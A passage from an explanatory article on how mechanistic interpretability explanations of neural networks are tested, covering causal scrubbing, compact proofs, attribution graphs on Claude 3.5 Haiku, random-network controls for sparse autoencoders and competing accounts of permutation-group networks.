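Causal scrubbing, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research introduced in 2022, also tests what an explanation treats as irrelevant. If, according to the explanation, only *a* + *b* matters at a certain place in the network, then researchers should be able to replace the activation there with one from any input that has the same inner sum. In the run on (1, 2, 3), they can take the activation for the inner sum from a run on (0, 3, 8), and the activation for *c* from a run on (7, 7, 3). They fill all the parts that the explanation ignores with activations from unrelated inputs. The output should still be 6. If the network also uses *a* by itself, or relies on a part that the explanation leaves out, these replacements will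 usually change the output.

Researchers often measure how much a change harms a language model by the increase in its loss, which is its average prediction error. They compare the loss of the full model, the loss after they ablate the part under study, and the loss after they replace that part with the explanation's version of it.

loss recovered = (*L*ablated − *L*explained) ÷ (*L*ablated − *L*full)

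If the full model has a loss of 2.0, the ablated model 10.0 and the model with the explanation spliced in 2.4, the result is (10.0 − 2.4) ÷ (10.0 − 2.0) = 7.6 ÷ 8.0, or 95 per cent.

A much weaker model might also have a loss of 2.4, the same as the spliced model. If the loss is a log loss, the full model typically gives the correct next word a probability of about 13.5 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for the spliced one. Suppose that each doubling of the computing power used in training lowers the loss by 3.5 per cent. Going from 2.4 to 2.0 then takes just over five doublings, or about 35 times as much computing power. The missing 5 per cent sounds small, but it could include everything that the full model learned and the weaker one did not.

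The percentage also depends on the baseline. The same explanation would recover 80 per cent if the baseline were a milder ablation with a loss of 4.0, and nothing if it were the weaker model with a loss of 2.4.

One participant in the debate points out that, by this measure, GPT-2 small, a tiny model from 2019, recovers most of the loss between a mean-ablated model and GPT-4. Much of the loss concerns grammar and common phrases, which small models handle well. By the participant's rough estimate, an explanation of GPT-4 that recovered less than 98 per cent of the loss would describe a model no better than GPT-3.5. The reply is that GPT-4's advantage may lie in a few crucial places where the weaker model goes wrong, so an explanation could cover those places without a near-perfect average. This is possible, but the average would not show whether the explanation covers them, which is another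 reason to distrust it. Researchers who report loss recovered should therefore also report the loss itself and the size of an ordinary model with the same loss.

Explanations of single components often recover far less than 95 per cent of the loss. An induction head is an attention head that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts whatever followed it. Two participants, one of them relying on causal scrubbing results, estimate that replacing such a head with code that does exactly this would recover only 10 to 20 per cent. One of the best cases they mention is a head in GPT-2 small that lowers the probability of words that have already appeared. An explanation based on this behaviour recovered 77 per cent on ordinary text, but a more specific version recovered only 30 to 40 per cent. Vague explanations have an advantage in this kind of test because they leave more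 of the original computation in place.

### Compact proofs

The tests described so far use samples of inputs, while a compact proof covers every input in a defined range. It uses an explanation to prove that a network's accuracy is at least a certain value, with less calculation than trying every input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that compact proofs can be used to grade causal-mechanistic explanations obtained by any other method.

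The networks that pick the largest of four numbers are small enough for a comparison with brute force. They have 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. Gross and colleagues wrote programs that take a network's weights and compute a lower bound on its accuracy, together with a mathematical argument that the bound holds for any weights. They measured the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations the program needs. Altogether they tried 102 strategies, including these:

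| Proof | What it uses from the explanation | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | The network's separate paths; the unimportance of order | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | More of the account of attention and copying | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic with simplified matrices | Also the simple structure of two large matrices | 2²¹ (2 million) | 61.0% |

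The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower. It checks only sequences with at most three distinct numbers and derives a bound for the rest. The shortest proofs guarantee almost nothing if they don't use knowledge of the mechanism. One that relied on a generic simplification of a matrix gave a bound of 0.0003 per cent.

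The bounds fall because Gross and colleagues set the unexplained parts of the network to the values that would do the most harm, a method they call "pessimal ablation". In the explanation, a number receives about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one. For the input (50, 50, 50, 51), the 51 gets about 53 per cent of the attention and the three 50s share the rest. With such a narrow lead, small leftover terms elsewhere in the network could change the answer. They rarely do in practice, but a proof has to rule it out.

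The problem grows with the number of leftover terms. Suppose ten of them vary independently and evenly between −0.3 and 0.3, and the right answer leads by 2. Their sum will typically be about 0.5 in either direction, which is too small to change the answer. In the worst case it is 3, which is enough to reverse it. Zero ablation would make the terms look like noise, but a proof must cover the worst case unless someone can explain why the sum never gets that large. Gross and colleagues identify this accumulation of unstructured errors as a key challenge for the method.

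This makes compact proofs the strictest test, but a low bound does not refute an explanation, which may be correct about the main mechanism and leave out only the rest. A high bound guarantees the network's accuracy, but does not show that each step of the explanation is correct. The brute-force proof gives the best bound without any understanding of the network, so the bound is informative only together with the proof's length.

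*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) partly addresses the accumulation of errors in deeper networks. Many networks contain normalisation steps, which rescale a list of *d* numbers so that they add up to 0 and their squares add up to *d*. No single number can then exceed √(*d* − 1), so the bound at these points does not loosen with depth, although it can still loosen between them. It may also be very loose to begin with. In GPT-2 small, where *d* is 768, it allows values up to 27.7, while a typical value is around 1.

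### Attribution graphs on Claude 3.5 Haiku

Nobody has a compact proof for a commercial language model. Researchers studying these models instead combine an approximate map of the computation with interventions that check parts of it. The best-known example is Anthropic's March 2025 work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then its lightweight commercial model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) described the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied it. The example about Dallas, Texas and Austin comes from this work.

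A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between words, and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process the information at each word separately. Ameisen and colleagues train a cross-layer transcoder to replace the MLP layers. It resembles an SAE, but it predicts the MLP layers' output, and each feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and all later ones. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active on each word or word piece, and has a reconstruction error of about 22 per cent. When the best transcoder replaced the MLP layers in a smaller 18-layer model, the model predicted the same next word as the original on half of a set of test prompts.

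To study one prompt, researchers make the stand-in model match the original exactly. They add "error nodes", which correct the transcoder's errors, and fix the attention patterns at their values from the original run. These changes guarantee identical outputs, so the match is not evidence that the features are right.

With attention fixed, features influence one another in a simple additive way. The strength of the connection from a feature *s* to a feature *t* is

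*A*(*s* → *t*) = *a*(*s*) × *w*(*s* → *t*)

where *a* is the activity of *s* and *w* is the weight between them. If a "Texas" feature has an activity of 3 and a weight of 0.4 to "say Austin", it contributes 1.2. If a "capital" feature contributes 0.6 and an error node 0.5, the total input to "say Austin" is 2.3. The attribution graph contains all such connections for the prompt, often millions of them. An algorithm then removes the less important ones, which typically reduces the number of nodes tenfold and the share of behaviour explained by 20 per cent. Finally, people label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

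Two scores measure how much of a graph runs through features rather than error nodes. The replacement score counts only paths to the output that start at the prompt rather than at an error node. The completeness score gives each node partial credit for the share of its input that doesn't come from error nodes. On one example prompt, a cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness, while separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.37 and 0.78. Both scores apply to the stand-in model, so they don't show whether the original model works the same way.

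To test their graph, Lindsey and colleagues intervened on the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened but the "say a capital" features stayed largely the same, as the graph predicted. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is close to an interchange intervention, although replacing Texas with something other than a US state sometimes required a stronger intervention.

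Another test used a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The graph suggested that the model had selected "rabbit" as a possible rhyme at the line break, before writing the second line. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and added one for "green" at different points in the text. This changed the last word only when they did it at the line break, which is strong evidence for the graph's explanation of this poem. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

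Other predictions were less exact. For 36 + 59, the graph showed one path for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the feature for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the feature for a final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

Ameisen and colleagues also ran more systematic checks. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the real model. When they disturbed the stand-in and the real model in the same way, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction. The discrepancies then grew considerably from layer to layer, so short stretches of a graph are more trustworthy than long chains.

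Some of the agreement is also trivial. In these experiments, researchers hold activations at fixed values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that direct effects before that layer match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* estimates that its attribution graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts tried. The published cases are successes, and even those capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Many of the failures occur because the graphs do not show why the model attends to particular earlier words. Given a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that "Sally" came from earlier in the text, but not that the model attended to it because the word before it was "Aunt".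 For a multiple-choice question, the graph showed the model copying the letter B from the right option, but not how it identified that option as right. Error nodes caused other failures. When a user disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so researchers could not trace why the model refused.

These gaps matter most when the method is used for safety checks. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that a search that found nothing dangerous would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

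### Attempts to test and improve the graphs

Several groups have tried to include attention in the graphs. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces attention layers with many small units, few of which are active at once. In a two-layer transformer, this produced a clear graph of induction, the mechanism missing from the "Sally" example. Neuronpedia, a public site for interpretability tools, now offers graphs that include such units.

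*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) changes the model instead, training GPT-2 further to make its attention sparse. Afterwards, 90 per cent of the attribution ran through 3.4 times fewer attention heads and 16.1 times fewer connections between positions than in the ordinary model. In one example, five heads did work that had involved more than forty. The resulting graphs are simpler, but they explain the retrained model, and the original may work differently. The same reservation applies to networks trained from the start to have few non-zero weights.

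*Circuit-Diff* (2026) tests whether a graph's scores respond to a known change. The experimenters edited a fact stored in a model but kept using the transcoder from the unedited version. On prompts about the edited fact, the median replacement score fell by about 0.3, while completeness fell by only about 0.06. Neither changed much on prompts about related facts. The drop in the replacement score therefore correctly indicated that the transcoder no longer fitted the model on prompts about the edited fact. Completeness fell so little because the error nodes absorbed the mismatch, so a high completeness score is weak evidence that a graph fits the model.

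A graph built for one prompt may not apply to a paraphrase of it. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, replaced words with synonyms and compared the 20 most active features before and after. They used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features in both sets by the number in at least one. If 11 of the 20 features stay the same, the index is 11 ÷ 29, or 0.38. For an SAE on GPT-2, the average across layers was 0.37 after they changed a single word and 0.13 after another model rephrased the whole sentence. For an SAE on the newer Gemma 2 2B, the averages were higher, at 0.78 and 0.54.

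GPT-2 changed its own prediction of the next word for 21 per cent of the single-word replacements, so some of the new features may accurately reflect the network's sensitivity to small changes in wording. The changes in features would be strong evidence against the explanation if the network had treated the original and altered sentences alike.

Ladner and Althoff separate the two problems by measuring faithfulness directly. They define a region of activation space around a sentence and its variants, and use verification software to bound the largest error that the stand-in can make anywhere in that region. For a transcoder *T* that stands in for an MLP layer, the condition is

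|MLP(*h*) − *T*(*h*)| ≤ δ for every *h* in the region and every component of the output

Further training that took this bound into account reduced δ by about 90 per cent for one GPT-2 SAE. Even then, only two or three of the top 20 features were guaranteed to stay in place. The guarantee applies to one layer at a time, because the software cannot yet follow a region through a whole language model. Unlike a compact proof, which covers the performance of the entire network, it bounds only how far the stand-in's output can stray.

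### Tests on systems that people already understand

Researchers can check a method's results directly by applying it to a system that people already understand. Jonas and Kording did this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with about 3,500 transistors, while it ran three video games, including Donkey Kong and Space Invaders. They then analysed the simulated chip with standard neuroscience methods.

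"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" applied neuroscience methods to a chip running video games. The methods found real patterns but did not reveal how the chip processes information. One method was ablation, disabling transistors one at a time, and it showed that some transistors were necessary for one game but not the others. These transistors perform elementary operations, such as parts of an addition, that only that game happened to need. A neuroscientist with similar data about a brain might have announced the discovery of Donkey Kong transistors. The ablation results were accurate, but it would have been a mistake to infer a component's function from the behaviour that stops without it. An interchange intervention, which replaces a component's value with the value it takes on another input, can catch this kind of error, because a hypothesis about addition predicts which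 wrong sum should result.

In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire tried attribution graphs on a mechanism that other researchers had partly worked out by hand. Given a prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small tends to complete the second date with a later year. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien traced this to MLP neurons that raise the scores of years after the starting year and lower those of earlier ones. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features and examined the most influential ones for the 1711 prompt.

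Many of the features were relevant, and the method found them without the laborious experiments of the earlier study. But together they did not form the same mechanism. The most influential feature for one of the likely answers promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 90. Another contributed only when the starting year was exactly 11, more like an entry in a lookup table than a comparison. Others promoted even numbers or multiples of 5, and one promoted small numbers, which is the opposite of what the task requires.

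Goodfire suggests that some of the difference may come from choosing features using a single prompt, whereas the earlier study combined many. The method for measuring each feature's effect on the answer may also suit neurons better than transcoder features. The earlier account was only partial, so the additional features are not necessarily errors. But the comparison shows that a graph can contain sensible, well-labelled features and still give a different impression of how a network does a task.

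When researchers build a network by hand, they know the right explanation of how it works. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, uses a hand-built network that computes (*a* XOR *b*) AND (*c* XOR *d*), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer computes the two XORs and the second combines them. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the network's activations on all 16 possible inputs, but none of its second-layer features were active. Its first-layer features acted as a lookup table that mapped inputs directly to the answer. Yet removing the second layer's neuron from the real network destroys the computation.

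The cause is how training penalises activity. A feature that writes to two layers with a strength of 1 in each is penalised for the combined length, √2 or about 1.4, while two separate features would receive a total penalty of 2. Training therefore favours a transcoder that does in one step what the network does in two. In GPT-2 and Gemma 2, cross-layer transcoders also concentrated their activity or influence in early layers, while separate transcoders for each layer did not. This is only suggestive, since nobody knows the true circuits in those models. Still, if a cross-layer graph shows no intermediate step, it would be rash to conclude that the model took a shortcut. The Texas step in the Dallas example is better supported, because swapping it for California changed the real model's answer.

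A transcoder can also learn a mechanism that the network does not have. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, starts from a network that computes the absolute value of each number in a list separately. If one particular list makes up 5 per cent of the training data, the transcoder learns a false feature for that list. Its outputs are accurate, but it responds differently from the network when one number in the list changes slightly. Olah added a penalty for such differences, and the false feature disappeared. Real networks are harder to match in this way, because a neuron involved in several overlapping features also responds to changes unrelated to the active feature. A transcoder forced to match all those responses would reproduce the interference along with the mechanism.

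## Checking whether a false explanation would pass the same tests

A close fit between an explanation and a network is good evidence for the explanation only if a false one would have fitted worse. Researchers can check this by applying the method to a system that lacks the mechanism in question and seeing whether the method still reports it, or by looking for a rival explanation that fits the same network just as well. Both checks have exposed flaws in methods that score well on ordinary tests.

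### Looking where there is nothing to find

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues placed a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard statistical analysis. They found places in the salmon's brain where activity seemed to vary with the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested a great many places without correcting for the number of comparisons. If researchers test 1,000 places and accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm at each, they should expect about 50 false alarms.

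*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability needs similar controls. Its simplest example is BERT, an older language model, with random weights instead of trained ones. When it processed 300 sentences from film reviews, some components of its activations correlated with whether the review was favourable. A correction for multiple comparisons should remove these correlations. A probe also classified the sentences better than chance, and the correction would not fix this, because the probe had probably found a real signal. A random network still turns each word into its own pattern of activity, and a probe can learn which patterns go with "wonderful" and which with "dreadful", so the probe's success does not show that the network computes sentiment.

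If a method gives the same result on a trained and an untrained network, that result is no evidence of anything the network learned. It may still correctly describe something else, such as the input.

### Saliency maps on untrained networks

Researchers first used this control widely on saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly matter most to an image classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) start with the function *f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. Its weights show how sensitive the output is to each input, so an explanation based on sensitivity must change when the weights do. The same should hold for a deep network, whose weights hold everything it learned in training.

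Researchers replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones, either in a single layer or layer by layer until nothing learned was left, and compared the saliency maps before and after. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, describes a second test, in which they trained a network on the same images with shuffled labels. Such a network can only memorise, so its maps should differ from those of a network that learned the true labels. The researchers measured similarity in three ways, including the rank correlation between pixels. Two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced maps that depended on neither the weights nor the training data, though these maps had done well on other measures of quality. A program that only traces edges would also outline a bird in a photograph, and people would find the outline convincing.

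The test can mislead when each image shows one object on a plain background, because a map from a random network may resemble a correct map simply by highlighting the only object there. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation now passed, because it highlighted the object that determined the label and its maps looked different from those of a random network. Plain backpropagation also passed, so this evidence gave no reason to prefer it to guided backpropagation.

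The earlier failure therefore depended partly on the images. A control is most informative on a task where copying the input would give the wrong answer. Such a task is hard to arrange with ordinary photographs, because nobody knows the correct saliency map for them.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the same kind of control on SAEs. They used the Pythia language models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on five versions of each:

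- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before training
- the trained model with every weight replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the original embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words at the model's input
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of a word's embedding each time the word occurs

The SAEs had 64 times as many entries as the activations had dimensions, and 32 entries could be active at once. A language model labelled 100 entries from each SAE, basing each label on the passages that activated the entry. It then received passages with certain words marked, and had to judge from the label whether those words had activated the entry. The score is the probability that the model rates a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

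In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, and only the version with noise as input scored close to 0.5. Reconstruction quality followed a broadly similar pattern. Heap and colleagues also trained SAEs on ten times as much data for some models, which made no qualitative difference. Trained and random versions were easier to tell apart in small models, and the random versions of the 70-million-parameter model scored relatively low. This agrees with Bricken and colleagues, who had found that such scores separated trained from random single-layer transformers.

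One reply is that random networks preserve real structure from the data. Suppose an input *x* is a sum of feature directions, *x* = *Dz*, where the columns of *D* are the directions and *z* lists the few features that are active. A layer that multiplies *x* by a random matrix *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*, which changes the directions but leaves *z* the same. In the earlier example with three colours in two dimensions, a random matrix would turn and stretch the arrows, but an input containing only red would still lie along a single arrow, so an SAE that found these arrows would not be making an error.

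Heap and colleagues accept that this may be what happens, and their noise control supports it. When a word has no consistent embedding, the network has no structure to pass on, and the scores collapse. They also found signs that random networks can make their inputs look sparser than they were, even when the input was Gaussian noise. They did not settle which effect matters more in language models.

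The features themselves differed between trained and randomised networks. Entries from the randomised networks typically responded to one word, such as "papers", "trainers" or "tasks", in any context. Heap and colleagues measured this by the entropy of an entry's activity over words, which is 0 bits for an entry that responds to a single word and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models but not in randomised ones. Some entries in trained models had both high entropy and good labels, which suggests that they represent something more general than a word. A label score does not reflect how abstract an entry is, so an average over 100 entries hides this difference.

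Language may also be a special case, because rare words tend to have distinct meanings and a random network can preserve the identity of the words in its input. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on chess-playing transformers and got much better results from trained networks than from random ones. A knight fork depends on where several pieces stand, so it can't be identified from any single input symbol.

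### Measuring what training adds

Since a random network can pass on real information, the useful quantity is how much better the trained network does. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this comparison into a significance test. Researchers apply a method to the trained network and to *B* randomised copies, and calculate

*p* = (1 + number of randomised copies that score at least as high) ÷ (*B* + 1)

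If none of 20 random networks matches the trained network, *p* is 1/21, or 0.048, so 20 are enough to reach the usual 5 per cent threshold.

The paper applies it to three probing tasks, using 100 randomised copies of the network for each. In the first, probes predicted the sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences. Every layer of trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. In the second, probes predicted parts of speech, and only the middle layers beat the random networks. The other layers also contain grammatical information, but much of it is already in the embeddings and remains after they pass through random layers.

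The third task was to read the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. Others have cited results of this kind as evidence that language models have a map of the world. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent by the end of the network, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The final trained layers did clearly better than the random ones, so the trained model does add some geographical structure. But comparing the layers only with guessing would greatly overstate their contribution, because much of the information was already in the embeddings.

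Among the possible controls, randomising one block of layers shows what that block contributes, training a probe on shuffled labels shows what it can memorise, and testing a partly trained network shows when the structure appears. A claim that a model "represents" something should therefore be reported with the comparison that supports it. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses, but not practical benchmarks, since a method may look useful for reasons unrelated to the network.

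### Random dictionaries and known features

Researchers can also randomise the SAE and leave the network alone. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, after testing SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. To make the artificial activations, they generated 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and added up about 20 at a time. They then trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 entries and a target of 20 active ones. They counted a feature as recovered if some entry's direction had a cosine similarity with it above 0.8.

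When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE types accounted for roughly 67 per cent of the variance in the data. One of them, BatchTopK, recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features, although that variance figure would normally suggest a fairly good dictionary. The fourth type, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of entries for every input, recovered 99.9 per cent of the features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types accounted for about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK then recovered 43 per cent of the features. The others recovered between 7 and 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common.

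Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features. The TopK result also shows that the task was possible, at least when the features were equally common. The artificial features occurred independently of one another, unlike those in real text, and Korznikov and colleagues expect correlated features to be even harder to recover.

For the second experiment, they trained SAEs with 73,728 entries each on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, keeping parts of each SAE at or near random values. A "frozen decoder" has random directions that never change, so training can affect only when each entry is active. A "frozen encoder" has fixed random weights for determining when each entry is active, and training changes only the entry's threshold and direction. In a "soft-frozen decoder", the directions can change but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their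 random starting values.

The soft-frozen SAEs came close to fully trained ones. One type accounted for 79 per cent of the variance, compared with 85 per cent after full training. Another scored 0.88 for label accuracy, compared with 0.90. The researchers also tested whether swapping entries could change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language. On this test, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.73 and the fully trained one 0.72.

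Korznikov and colleagues describe the baselines as matching trained SAEs, but the soft-frozen version's result is less damaging to SAEs than it sounds, because training can still change its directions a lot. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, and a 37-degree turn can raise a direction's similarity with a chosen target to about 0.6. The strictly frozen versions are closer to a true control, and they did much worse on some measures. They accounted for only 58 to 60 per cent of the variance and scored roughly 0.57 to 0.63 on editing facts.

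Even strict freezing made little difference to how well the single best entry predicted a concept, such as the topic of a news story. With 225 entries active at a time, the best entry was right 70 per cent of the time in both a frozen-decoder SAE and a fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that, as with the dead salmon, some of the tens of thousands of entries will match almost any concept by chance.

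The paper presents its results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves, and that seems right. The experiments show that good scores on four common measures are not enough to validate a dictionary. They also set a clear target for new types of SAE, which is to beat the frozen versions by a wide margin.

### Two accounts of networks that combine permutations

A method can pass every control and still fail to rule out either of two explanations. *Evaluating Explanations*, by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, opens with the best-documented case, a pair of accounts of small networks that learn to combine the elements of a group. A group is a set whose elements can be combined and undone, like rotations or rearrangements.

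The main example is S₅, the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The network receives two rearrangements, *x* and *y*, and must output the rearrangement equivalent to *y* followed by *x*. Each hidden neuron adds a number that depends on *x* to a number that depends on *y*, applies a ReLU, and raises or lowers the score of each of the 120 possible answers.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda concluded in 2023 that the network multiplies matrices. Each rearrangement can be written as a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement. On this account, the network forms the matrices for *x* and *y*, multiplies them, and compares the product with each candidate answer *z* using the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, of the matrix for "*x* after *y*, then undo *z*". For one set of four-by-four matrices, this trace is the number of objects that end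 up where they started, minus one. The right answer returns every object to its starting place and scores 4, while a wrong answer scores at most 2.

Stander and colleagues studied the same task and architecture, and in 2024 proposed a process of elimination that does not involve multiplying matrices. On their account, each neuron's activity depends on whether a condition holds, such as whether the combined rearrangement moves the object in place 1 to place 4. If it does, the contributions from *x* and *y* cancel and the neuron stays silent. If it does not, the neuron may fire, which favours all the answers that move the object somewhere else. The 24 rearrangements that move the object to place 4 form a set called a coset, and the network would find its answer by ruling out such sets.

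Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had described real properties of individual neurons but neither had explained how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues did not explain how the ReLU step, which supposedly multiplies the matrices, works. Stander and colleagues did not say how large the contributions from *x* and *y* are when they fail to cancel, or exactly how a neuron affects each answer. They also left out the bias.

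The missing piece is a set of vectors that the matrices permute. For S₅, the simplest such set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, one for each object. A network needs one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of these vectors.

A simplified version with numbers shows how they produce the answer. Places 1 to 5 have the codes −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The neuron for "object *i* ends in place *j*" takes the code of the place whose object *x* moves to *j*, and subtracts the code of the place where *y* puts object *i*. If *y* moves object 1 to place 3 and *x* moves the object in place 3 to place 4, the neuron for "1 ends in 4" computes 0 − 0 and has an activity of 0. If *x* also moves the object in place 5 to place 2, the neuron for "1 ends in 2" computes 2 − 0 and has an activity of 2.

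An active neuron lowers the score of every answer that moves *i* to *j* by its full activity, and raises every other answer's score by a quarter of that amount. The activities of the 25 neurons always add up to 20. The right answer contains only moves whose neurons are silent, so its score is a quarter of 20, or 5. Every wrong answer contains at least one move whose neuron is active, and scores at most 3.75.

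The revised account keeps elimination from Stander and colleagues and adds the matrices from Chughtai and colleagues that fix the exact numbers. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's dependence on its input has this form exactly when it has both of the properties that the earlier papers reported. The account also explains why networks learn one set of four-by-four matrices much more often than another of the same size, which was a puzzle in the earlier data. The smallest set of vectors has five members for the common matrices and ten for the rare ones, so the rare ones need 100 neurons rather than 25.

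### What decided between the accounts

Causal interventions did not settle the dispute. Stander and colleagues tested their coset account by altering parts of the network, and the results were compatible with it. But Wu and colleagues got results in the same direction when they repeated the interventions on a network to which that account could not apply, so the coset account would have passed the same tests even where it was known to be false.

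Compact proofs gave a clearer answer. They use an explanation of a network to guarantee its accuracy with less work than trying every input. Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅.

| Basis of the proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every input | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Coset account | 0% | – |
| Revised account | 50.4% | 0.75 s |

The revised account guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks and nothing for about half, a split that the average does not show. Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that 45 networks did not follow the revised account. In some of these, a quantity that should have been the same for all neurons in a set varied, and in others, neurons for certain pairs were missing. For the other 55 networks, the average guaranteed accuracy was 91.7 per cent.

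This strongly supports the revised account in the networks it fits. The evidence against the coset account is weaker, because a compact proof can fail when an explanation is right but incomplete. Wu and colleagues also had to translate their rivals' informal description into a proof themselves, and they acknowledge that they may have made some assumptions more pessimistic than necessary. Gross, who led the original work on compact proofs, is one of Wu's co-authors. Still, anyone can check what the coset account omits, and the revised account explains more of the details.

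All 100 networks had the two properties that the earlier papers reported, including the 45 that work in some other way. A researcher who checked only those properties would have concluded that they understood all 100.

### How many explanations one network allows

The permutation dispute ended well because the two accounts were parts of a better one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined whether competing explanations can generally be expected to fit together this way. They trained networks on logic functions such as XOR, using networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. XOR can be computed as "*a* or *b*, but not both" or as "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*", which give the same outputs through different intermediate steps.

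In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, they first found 85 circuits that compute XOR correctly by themselves. Each circuit's neurons could be read as logic gates, consistently with their activations, in about 536 ways on average, which makes 45,543 explanations in total. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that passed every interchange intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, some for each algorithm.

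Larger networks allowed more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Networks that learned several logic functions at once had fewer explanations, though the decline stopped being significant after four functions. In a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the small final part alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

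The totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. Two circuits that differ by one dispensable neuron count as two explanations, though most researchers would call them versions of the same one. The different algorithms in the sample, however, are truly competing explanations. Large language models may have less spare capacity because they have to do so many things at once, but as Méloux and colleagues point out, anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models still has to show why.

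Weak tests cause part of the problem. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a network copies its input *X* to two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. The table compares the network with three explanations. In each explanation, only the listed neurons matter, and the others are set to 0.

| Explanation | *X* = 1 | *X* = 0 | *X* = 0, A set to 1 | *X* = 0, B set to 1 |
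|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network itself | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A alone | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All three explanations fit the network perfectly on normal inputs. Preferring simpler explanations makes things worse, because it rules out the correct one and leaves the other two tied. Setting single neurons by hand identifies the correct explanation. In general, adding interventions can shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly but never enlarge it. It is obvious which interventions to add in this network, but in a large one, a backup pathway may operate only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance where to look.

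### Mappings that do the network's work

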